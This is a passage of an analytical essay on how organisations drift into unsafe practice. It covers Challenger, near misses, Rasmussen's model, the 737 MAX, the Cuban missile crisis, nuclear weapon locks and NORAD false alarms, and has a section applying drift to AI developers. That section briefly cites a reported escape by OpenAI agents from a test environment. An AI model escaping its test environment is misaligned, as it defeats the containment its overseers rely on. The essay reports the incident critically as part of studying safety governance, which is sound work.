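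NASA's managers could nevertheless have been rational in the thin sense. Suppose that losing a shuttle costs $5 billion and a delay costs $1 million. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from launching is $50,000, so a delay would waste money. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 million, so a delay that removed the risk would be well worth its cost. The managers' mistake was in their belief about the risk rather than in how they weighed the costs, so the case contradicts the claim that an operator uses the information it holds.

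### Experiments on near misses

People tend to make this mistake even when they have no launch schedule to keep. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes experiments with students and NASA staff. In one, participants rated a manager whose project had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager much the same after a near miss as after a success, although only luck had prevented a failure.

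In another experiment, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated rover whose wheels could suffer damage. Everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Reading about the near misses made participants feel safer even though the statistics were the same.

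Past escapes are some evidence that the official figures are too pessimistic, but as with the 24 flights, a few escapes justify only a small change of mind. They are also a poor defence of the ratings, because a near miss reveals a problem that a clean success does not, and so should have lowered the manager's score.

Professional experience does not seem to stop people from treating close calls as successes. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read fictional stories about pilots who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The participants judged close calls much as they judged flights that ended safely.

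A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer if they see it as one that almost happened. Leaders may be able to influence how their staff interpret near misses. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News) reports on research using two decades of records of problems on unmanned NASA missions, which found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

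These experiments show that individuals misjudge luck, which is only one part of Vaughan's account. A laboratory participant decides alone and quickly, while NASA's engineers discussed the O-rings with colleagues for years, and such discussion could correct a mistake or reinforce it.

### Did the managers know enough to stop?

The rival reading of Challenger is that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead because they were behind schedule. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use Vaughan's work in *Unsafe at any AUC* but come close to this view. They write that the hazards in disasters like Challenger were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons.

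The strongest evidence for the rival reading comes from the evening before the launch. The people who knew the boosters best had specifically warned the managers against launching below a set temperature, and the launch would be 17°F colder than that. The managers also knew that gas had damaged the O-rings before. They had a reason to hurry, since NASA had already postponed the launch several times and the public was waiting to see a schoolteacher go into space.

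The evidence from earlier years favours Vaughan. NASA recorded its waivers and debated the erosion in formal reviews, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were hiding a gamble. The engineers who worked most closely on the boosters had themselves come to believe that the joint was an acceptable risk, as Vaughan told Times Higher Education. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, she concluded that nobody knowingly gambled with lives. A manager who privately believed the engineers' warning would also have had little reason to risk seven lives and the shuttle programme to avoid a short delay. But that argument is weaker if the delay would have hurt him personally and he expected others to take the blame for an accident.

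Feynman left the question of motive open. In the closing passage of his appendix, quoted by the blog Laboratorium (2003), he wrote that managers might have wanted to protect NASA's funding, or might sincerely have believed their figure, which would mean an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. Some engineers were optimistic too. Those at the company that made the main engines put the chance of an engine failure ending a mission at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300 and their managers at 1 in 100,000.

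NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as normal. NASA already knew how damaging the loss of a shuttle would be and had every reason to be careful, so the accident looks like strong, though not independent, support for Vaughan. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter of the official Columbia report that set out this explanation.

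Drift is the better explanation of how NASA came to fly with damaged O-rings. It doesn't fully excuse the final decision, because by then the managers had heard a clear objection and overruled it. They probably didn't believe the objection, and years of safe flights help to explain why. The rival view, that managers knowingly accepted the danger, would be much stronger if a record showed that one of them privately thought it much greater than he admitted to colleagues.

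### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

Vaughan's account is about one organisation, but the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers a general model of why work becomes more dangerous. He pictures work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. If work crosses the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and if it crosses the third, an accident can happen.

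People constantly vary how they do their jobs. Managers reward the variations that save money, and staff keep the ones that save effort, so the work gradually moves away from the budget and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary. Everyone can see the budget and feel the workload, but possibly nobody knows how close the safety boundary is.

Backups make that boundary harder to see. Suppose that three departments each look after one of three independent safeguards, and that each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. All three fail together 1 time in a million. If one department saves money and lets its failure rate rise to 1 in 10, the risk of all three failing is still 1 in 100,000. If all three departments do so, the risk is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times what it was, but there is still a 90 per cent chance that the next hundred operations will go well. How far one department can safely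 relax depends on how far the other two already have, which it may not know.

Rasmussen saw this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. A shipyard had added equipment, lorries were overloaded, and the ferry was taking too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Other decisions put the crew under time pressure and changed how they docked. People in different parts of the business were each trying to save money and could not see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that in a case like this, preventing the final mistake would only have delayed the accident until someone made a different one, which is plausible but almost impossible to test.

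The safety researcher Sidney Dekker took up the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). As Barkett and colleagues summarise him, competition pushes an organisation towards the boundary in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify. This connects Rasmussen's model with Vaughan's account. The work moves towards the boundary because this saves money and effort, and nobody moves it back because there have been no accidents.

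Every person in this model may be making sensible trade-offs, but they do not act as a single agent. A single agent running all three safeguards would have noticed the combined effect, though it could also drift if it looked only a short way ahead. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that performance and safety seem to conflict because organisations measure performance over months but can see safety only over many years. The conflict shrinks when managers plan further ahead.

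Pressure to save money does not always make an organisation less safe. The reactors Hausman studied were no less safe under profit-seeking owners, apparently because an outage immediately cost those owners money. Rasmussen's model fits best where unsafe work saves money now and costs nothing until there is an accident.

Jens Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps them going. He would rather show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it.

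### From Boeing to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues apply these ideas to AI developers. They identify four mechanisms of drift:

- **Production pressure:** people treat safety work as an obstacle to meeting a target.
- **False assurance from prior success:** people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** information gets lost, as Vaughan described at NASA.
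- **Erosion of independent oversight:** regulators come to trust the companies they should be checking.

They find the last of these most clearly in the Boeing 737 MAX. When Boeing's rival Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training. But the larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing at first intended MCAS only for rare situations, then gave it more control and let it rely on a single sensor. At each stage, someone judged the change acceptable. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly.

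The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

The 737 MAX is a doubtful example of drift. Barkett and colleagues themselves say that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns, which sounds more like a choice. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing defended the system to regulators by citing its good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Past success may have falsely reassured Boeing, or the people making the argument may have known better.

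Barkett and colleagues think all four mechanisms are at work in AI companies. Competition between developers, and between the United States and China, puts pressure on anyone whose safety test might delay a release. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people take this as proof that the model and the tests are good. Safety researchers may raise concerns that never reach the executives who decide on a release, and several have resigned publicly, saying their companies put products ahead of safety. The developers also write, apply and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them.

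These descriptions are plausible, but they do not show that standards have slipped. Deviance can be normalised only if there is already a standard, as there was with NASA's requirements for its O-rings, and AI developers are still deciding what their standards should be. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on its agents' escape from a test environment in July 2026, but an escape alone does not show that staff had grown used to the danger.

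A further weakness is that all three of the paper's cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that these cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to failure, and that for AI "consistency is not proof". The resignations and the changes to safety policies could also come from companies learning under difficult conditions. AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, though Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a danger does not prevent drift if the pressures stay the same.

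Its most useful proposal is a test of whether developers are learning or drifting. Researchers would collect every version of the developers' safety policies and record whether each change made them stricter or looser, and what had happened shortly before. Developers that are learning should change their policies after new information about safety, while those that are drifting should loosen them after competitors' moves.

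The test would be hard to apply when a single event, such as a rival's release of a more capable model, brings both new safety information and more competition. It also would not distinguish a drifting company from an amoral calculator, since a company that knowingly accepted more risk to keep up with a rival would loosen its policy at the same moments. To tell them apart, researchers would need internal records showing whether anyone had estimated the added risk before approving the change.

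## Did military forces do what leaders decided? The Cuban missile crisis

Internal records of this kind exist for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy taped many of his meetings, and historians can compare his decisions with naval orders, ships' logs and the memories of officers on both sides.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had decided to have nuclear missiles in place in Cuba before the United States noticed them. His general staff planned to send 36 medium-range and 24 longer-range missiles, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove them. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October.

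American universities have traditionally taught the crisis as "a shining example of crisis management", according to the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted by the U.S. Institute of Peace. But Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books that the president had started events but "no longer had control over them". The peaceful outcome supports Waltz's confidence in cautious rulers if both leaders controlled their forces, but the leaders' caution explains less of the peace if those forces several times did dangerous things that neither leader intended.

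### The case that the leaders were in control

Kennedy had clear aims. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, found from declassified records and interviews with officers that Kennedy wanted to remove the missiles and avoid a nuclear war. He rejected larger aims, such as overthrowing Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, but also refused to leave the missiles where they were.

Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites. But nobody in Washington knew how many sites there were, so an air strike might miss some, and the Soviet Union might respond by firing the surviving missiles or moving against West Berlin. A blockade would give both sides time to think, as The New York Review of Books explains, and Kennedy could still order an invasion later. He called it a "quarantine". The U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987) argues that the Soviet Union would have had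 to respond to an announced "blockade", whereas a "quarantine" was open to interpretation, though the ships did the same thing under either name.

Kennedy also chose an option that his forces had not prepared. On 1 October the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told the military chiefs to step up their planning for action against Cuba, and the next day he asked them to concentrate on being able to remove Castro. The Atlantic Fleet's blockade plan of 3 October called for stopping all shipping, with an option to mine Cuban ports, but Kennedy wanted to stop only offensive weapons. His choice counts against a strict reading of Allison's organisational model, in which leaders choose from the options that existing routines provide. Kennedy still needed the Navy's ships and much of its planning, however.

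Once the blockade began, Kennedy tried to slow the crisis down. He had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how Europe's leaders lost control in 1914, and had recommended it to his military chiefs. On 23 October he delayed the first boardings of Soviet ships to give Khrushchev longer to react. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and Kennedy postponed the air strikes that his advisers had discussed as a response.

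Khrushchev was cautious too. He ordered the ships carrying weapons to turn back, and he did not put Soviet forces on high alert. On 27 October Robert Kennedy warned the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union didn't. Khrushchev withdrew them in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

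Neither leader had planned far ahead. Bouchard found that Kennedy's advisers discussed military operations in great detail but rarely looked beyond the next step, and it is unclear what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. Khrushchev's secret deployment had also gone badly. Allison attributed the easily recognised missile sites to routine, but Bouchard thinks that Soviet planners knowingly put speed ahead of concealment. The Soviets also had too few ships with hatches large enough to hide everything below deck. If Bouchard is right, a decision in Moscow explains much of the failure, though hurried crews still laid out their anti-aircraft missiles in the usual pattern.

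### Did the Navy run its own blockade?

Allison thought the Navy had disobeyed Kennedy. In the usual story, the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Kennedy ordered this over the Navy's protests. Allison inferred from the time and place of the first boarding that the destroyer had been waiting on the Navy's original line, 500 miles from Cuba, and concluded that the Navy had never moved the line.

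Bouchard says Kennedy instead told the Navy to delay its first boardings, which would also have given Khrushchev time. If Kennedy asked for a delay and not a new line, ships still waiting 500 miles out are not evidence of disobedience. However, Bouchard is vague about the wording, calling it "some sort of order".

Other evidence suggests that civilians were closely involved. McNamara went to the Navy's operations room for a briefing at 10 every evening. White House staff could listen to radio reports from the blockade, though Bouchard found no evidence that Kennedy ever spoke to a ship. The Atlantic Command's own history states that officials in Washington directed much of the operation.

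The Navy did resent this. Its chief, Admiral George Anderson, insisted on running operations from the Navy's own control room because "this is a Navy show". Bouchard relied heavily on what naval officers remembered 25 years later, and they had a reason to describe the Navy as obedient. But many of them also complained about interference from Washington, which suggests they hadn't simply ignored it.

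Orders failed more often because they arrived late or not at all. Captain Donald Lassell, who commanded a patrol between Cuba and Florida, sent an urgent recall to his ships from Key West. It took 38 hours to reach his flagship, which was at most 150 miles away. He had to send the message by helicopter; otherwise, no ships would have patrolled there for the first day and a half. The aircraft carrier Essex never received its order to join the blockade, although it was due to intercept a Soviet ship the next morning. It arrived in time only because the admiral on board had already moved it closer on his own authority.

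Washington's wish for control helped to cause these delays. When Kennedy's advisers wanted more detail, they risked waiting longer for it, because the extra traffic could overload the Navy's radio circuits. Suppose a circuit can carry 100 messages an hour and officers send 110. The backlog grows by 10 messages an hour, and after two days a new message has to wait nearly five hours. Marking it urgent helps only if most of the others aren't urgent. During the crisis the Navy's monthly traffic more than tripled, officers gave far too many messages high priority, and many of their reports and orders were very long.

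### Tests, patrols and alarms

Much of what historians know about the following five episodes comes from Sagan's archival research. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of nuclear mishaps follows his book wherever sources disagree, so finding a story in several places doesn't independently confirm it. All five episodes happened while US forces were on alert. The military measures readiness on the DEFCON scale, from 5 in peacetime to 1 in war, and most forces had gone to DEFCON 3.

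Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was a test site for long-range missiles. Early in the crisis, Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and long-range missiles, took over the base's launchers. It fitted nine missiles with nuclear warheads and aimed them at communist countries, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg became a one stop shop for peace activists*. Another missile, an Atlas, was ready for a test flight when the alert began, as Sagan recounts in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The crew launched it unarmed early on 26 October, as scheduled.

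Launching the missile didn't disobey any order, because nobody had cancelled the test. No known record shows Kennedy or his advisers discussing the test. The launch certainly happened, but historians don't know whether the Soviet Union noticed it. A Soviet officer who knew about the nine warheads but not the test schedule would have had no quick way to tell that this missile was harmless.

On 27 October, a U-2 left Alaska on a routine flight towards the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American fighters that went to escort him home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, because ground crews had replaced their ordinary ones during the alert.

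This is the best documented of the five episodes because both leaders wrote about it the next day. Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, and Kennedy blamed a serious navigational error. Kennedy had learned of the flight only after it had gone wrong, and remarked that there was always somebody who didn't get the word. But the flights were still authorised, and nobody had ordered them to stop.

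The false alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin began around midnight on 25 October, when a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and took it for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases. Faulty wiring at Volk Field triggered the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they had good reason to think that war had begun. According to Daily Kos' *How a Bear Almost Ended the World*, an officer telephoned Duluth to check, and someone drove a jeep onto the runway to stop the planes.

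These fighters were meant to defend the United States and could not have bombed the Soviet Union. The more realistic danger was that a pilot would mistake an American bomber on alert for a Soviet one. The incident was over before anyone in Washington could have intervened. The details of the telephone call and the jeep are less certain than the alarm.

The false alarm at Moorestown, New Jersey, came from an improvised system. The existing warning radars faced north, so the air force had hurriedly pointed others at Cuba. On the morning of 28 October, operators at Moorestown reported a missile from Cuba that would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Air-defence headquarters learned that the report was false when nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came into view, and they had confused the two. Other radars that should have checked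 the report were not working. Officers at headquarters knew about the warning within minutes, but they had almost no time to consult the president before the predicted impact.

The air force was still installing the first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. One man who worked on them learned from the news that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, according to The World's *America's missileers stand ready to launch nuclear weapons* (2016). The Minuteman's design required crews in two separate launch centres to agree before a missile could fire, but only one centre was ready. To get missiles on alert quickly, staff worked around this safeguard, so for a time the crew of one centre could physically have launched a missile on its own. Technicians also had to keep taking missiles off alert to repair faults.

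The air force faced the always/never dilemma here and put readiness first. Local officers did so knowingly, but no known record shows that anyone presented the trade-off to Kennedy. There is better evidence for the workaround than for the danger it caused, because nobody tried to launch a missile.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October four Soviet submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy didn't know about. The captains had oral instructions to fire the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified records.

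On 24 October the Navy set out a procedure for signalling a submarine to surface. Ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and the submarine should come up heading east. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the Soviet submarine captains later said they never received it. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the signals, so the Navy was using a method they knew about when its ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59 on 27 October. Nobody in Washington knew that the signals might frighten a captain who had a nuclear weapon.

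B-59 surfaced that night. The National Security Archive (2022) published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. He described searchlights, gunfire past the submarine and planes 20 to 30 metres overhead. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said only that the captain "could have" dived and then used his weapons, believing that war had started.

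Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, went further and said that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the group, said that Savitsky panicked on the conning tower, the raised platform above the hull, and called for a dive and for the torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

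It is unclear from the witnesses' accounts when this happened. The Archive cites two other officers on B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, to support the story of a crisis after surfacing. The magazine Peace News argues that these two and Orlov all place the order while the submarine was still underwater. The writer Ross, who reports the historian Serhii Plokhy's findings, says B-59 surfaced because its batteries were low. That weakens the claim that Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky to surface, but not the claim that he helped to stop the torpedo launch.

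Writers also disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. Arms Control Wonk describes a vote among three officers that Arkhipov decided, but Ketov's version has no vote. The National Interest's *Exposed* notes that the warhead needed some preparation before anyone could fire it. In 2002 the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said that Arkhipov "saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The evidence can't support that claim, because nobody can know whether Savitsky would have fired.

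The submarine commanders had reasons to say little. Their draft report of December 1962 doesn't mention the incident, and the Archive says they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Arkhipov resented the newspaper article that revealed it. His reluctance to discuss the incident makes his description of Savitsky's confusion more believable, but his not mentioning an order isn't good evidence that there was none. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo. If so, he was in a similar position to the cut-off commander in the example of states A and B, who mistook explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

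### The reported launch order on Okinawa

The evidence for a second near-launch is much weaker. In 2015 John Bordne, a former US airman, said that his crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa had received a coded order to launch nuclear cruise missiles before dawn on 28 October 1962. Ota (2015), in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, reported that the codes matched. The captain became suspicious because forces were only at DEFCON 2 and three of the crew's four missiles had targets outside Russia. According to Bordne, the captain sent two armed men to stop another crew from launching, and headquarters then withdrew the order.

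Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* found six other airmen from the Okinawa sites who disputed this. Ota's case depended on an unnamed second witness. When the newspaper traced him, he said he had been in another room and had never heard of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later. Air force historians found no record of the incident.

*Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025) raises further objections. Mindling, who helped write a history of these missiles, found no evidence that forces in the Pacific went to DEFCON 2. Carlo Croce, a former launch officer on Okinawa, told him that crews had no launch keys and didn't know their targets. Croce served there from 1965, so procedures could have changed by then, but an airman who served in 1962 also told *Stars and Stripes* that Bordne couldn't have known the targets.

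Sagan told the newspaper that missing records would not disprove the story, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. That is a reason to keep looking for evidence, but it does not make Bordne's account more credible. Mindling thinks that something unusual may have happened that night and that Bordne's memory has since exaggerated it. Unless other evidence turns up, the story should not be used to judge how well leaders controlled their forces.

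### Which parts of the assumption held

The leaders' behaviour fit the consistency claim better than the other three claims in the rational-actor assumption. Kennedy and Khrushchev each wanted to avoid nuclear war and gave up other things to do so. Staff at Malmstrom, however, had to choose between readiness and safety without knowing how much of one the president would give up for the other.

Unity also held fairly well in Washington, where Kennedy's advisers disagreed but he made the final decision. It failed in Europe. The NATO commander, General Lauris Norstad, decided not to raise the alert level after talking to the British prime minister. Mindling, citing Sagan, writes that the head of US air forces in Europe, General Truman Landon, raised his forces to DEFCON 3 without Norstad's knowledge. Landon had permission through air force channels, so each general could reasonably think he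 was following the proper procedure. Ota makes a similar claim about Strategic Air Command, that it went to DEFCON 2 without consulting Kennedy. This is less certain, because Bouchard places its alert under the direct control of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers.

The most common failure was that one group had information but the people who needed it did not get it in time. Air force officers knew about the Vandenberg test and the polar flight, and officials in Moscow had the Navy's instructions for submarines. Kennedy's ignorance of the nuclear torpedoes was not a failure of this kind, because nobody on the American side knew about them.

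It is harder to judge whether forces carried out leaders' decisions. They did carry out the largest ones. The US Navy stopped ships and delayed the first boardings, and Soviet forces removed the missiles from Cuba. In the clearest exception, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 on 27 October without Moscow's permission. The crews at Vandenberg and in Alaska, by contrast, followed valid orders and did not disobey the leaders, who had made no decision about those flights.

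Waltz was therefore largely right about how the two leaders would behave, but their caution did not extend to everything their forces were doing. This does not establish how close any of these episodes came to causing a war. More caution from the president would not have prevented the faulty alarm at Volk Field. To prevent the test launch or the stray flight, he would have needed someone to search the military's schedules for anything the Soviet Union might mistake for an attack. On 28 October, the day the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles, Kennedy promised Khrushchev precautions against another stray flight.

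## Do nuclear forces follow and learn from their safety rules?

Kennedy could promise precautions, but military personnel would have to take them day after day once the crisis had passed. By 1962 engineers had begun to build some precautions into the weapons, so that less would depend on the people handling them. Civilian leaders often wanted these controls more than the armed forces did, so the forces' response to them is a fair test of whether an operator that knows about a danger will give something up to reduce it.

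### Pairs, locks and bombs that fail safely

The two-person rule is the simplest of these controls. To fire a Minuteman missile today, a crew must first enable it with a code, a step that Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. The two crew members must then act together to cast a "launch vote". This prevents an officer who has lost his mind or misread an order from firing the missile, as long as the other officer is awake and exercises independent judgement.

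The rule was little help when the bomb was on another country's aircraft. Around 1960, American inspectors found German and Turkish planes ready on NATO runways, carrying live American bombs, with German and Turkish pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and one of the inspectors, the physicist Harold Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

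Engineers responded with the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon. Early versions took three or four digits. A thief who tried one four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later locks take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allows five attempts, the thief's chance of guessing the code is 1 in 200,000. Designers also built newer weapons to ruin themselves if anyone tries to wire around the lock.

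The Joint Chiefs of Staff at first argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", which is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. They changed their minds when they saw that locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis, they could scatter locked bombs among many bases, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, and worry less about somebody seizing one. Even so, the work went slowly. When two NATO allies, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took two more years. The Navy left locks off its weapons at sea, which was sensible because foreign troops never hold those weapons and a submarine may be unable to receive a code. Its submarines relied on launch procedures that involve most of the crew.

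A different set of controls protects against accidents. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by Plummer and Greenwood, begins with the "separables", early bombs whose nuclear core stayed outside the weapon until a crew needed it. Later bombs came fully assembled, which made them quicker to use but meant that a fire or crash could reach the core and the explosives together.

One-point safety deals with that danger. In an implosion bomb, a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes the core evenly from all sides. The whole shell has to detonate with extremely precise timing to give the full yield (Crawford, 2023). If a bullet sets off one part first, the shell squeezes the core unevenly. The American standard is that an explosion starting at any one point must have less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Designers have to show by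 analysis that a weapon meets this standard, and their analysis has sometimes been wrong. Three-dimensional computer models showed that some weapons were less safe than earlier two-dimensional models had indicated.

Engineers also had to keep stray electricity away from the detonators. They put two "strong links" in the circuit. Each should fail to block a stray current less than once in 1,000 accidents, so both should fail together less than once in a million. Because a fire might destroy both links at once, a common-cause failure, the designers added a "weak link", a part that melts early and disables the bomb.

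Getting the new safety devices into older bombs took much longer than inventing them. At Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, the engineer Bob Peurifoy and his allies campaigned for almost two decades against considerable resistance. Their superiors knew about the danger, so the delay looks more like a choice than an oversight. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), the laboratory's own account, credits accidents, incidents and tests with teaching it what a safe design needed. One such lesson came in 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs failed.

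### The dispute over the eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the secret code for enabling the missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. He said the Air Force had cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that when a congressional committee asked about this, the Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

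Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 edition gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and a photograph shows them in that position. The setting alone would not prove his case, but the launch checklist also has no step for dialling in a real code before firing. A crew member simply turned a switch. An unlock code first appears in the checklist in 1978.

The best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. Crews had therefore held the code all along, and the lock could not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch without orders. Blair is probably also right that the code was all zeros, but that matters less because crews had the code anyway.

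The command made the change to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and would need to sleep. One officer could not safely sleep beside a panel that was ready to fire, so the command fitted new panels that worked only with a code sent in the launch order. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years in violation of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. If so, the command installed a real lock only when doing so helped it to legalise an existing practice and cut its payroll. The lock has since become a serious obstacle. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that changing the codes now means visiting each missile site, which can take up to 20 hours.

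### Two false warnings in seven months

Locks can stop a crew from acting without orders, but they don't protect against leaders who order an attack because of a false alarm. In the United States, recognising false alarms is mainly the job of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined reports from satellites and radars and passed the result to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. They sent out false warnings of attack on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980.

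| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Data from a simulated attack entered the live system | A failed chip put 2s where messages should have shown zeros |
| **Clue** | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Sensors showed no missiles, and command posts saw different numbers |
| **Reaction** | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific airborne command post took off |
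| **Main correction** | A separate test site | A new message format and automatic checks |

The November warning was convincing because somebody had designed it to look like a Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the apparent attack as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo from the defense secretary, Harold Brown, telling President Jimmy Carter how officers had found the error. Satellites and some radars reported directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officers noticed such contradictions within a minute and ruled out an attack in under six.

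A later briefing from the National Security Archive is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. According to the briefing, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". Brown was reassuring the president, so he had a reason to present the episode as orderly. In both versions, the alarm ended before anyone convened the conference that would have included Carter.

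In the early hours of 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Its officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed what followed for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The warning vanished, then returned showing land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles as well. All the command posts soon decided that the data were false, because the numbers changed erratically, as they would not in a real attack. The Pacific command's aircraft still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was already following the alert procedure.

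One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff, wrote that William Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the first June alert began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and Odom said he had listened to that night's conference call and found it "eerie". A faulty chip that put 2s among zeros could also easily have produced the figure of 2,200.

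### Why the first repair did not prevent the second alarm

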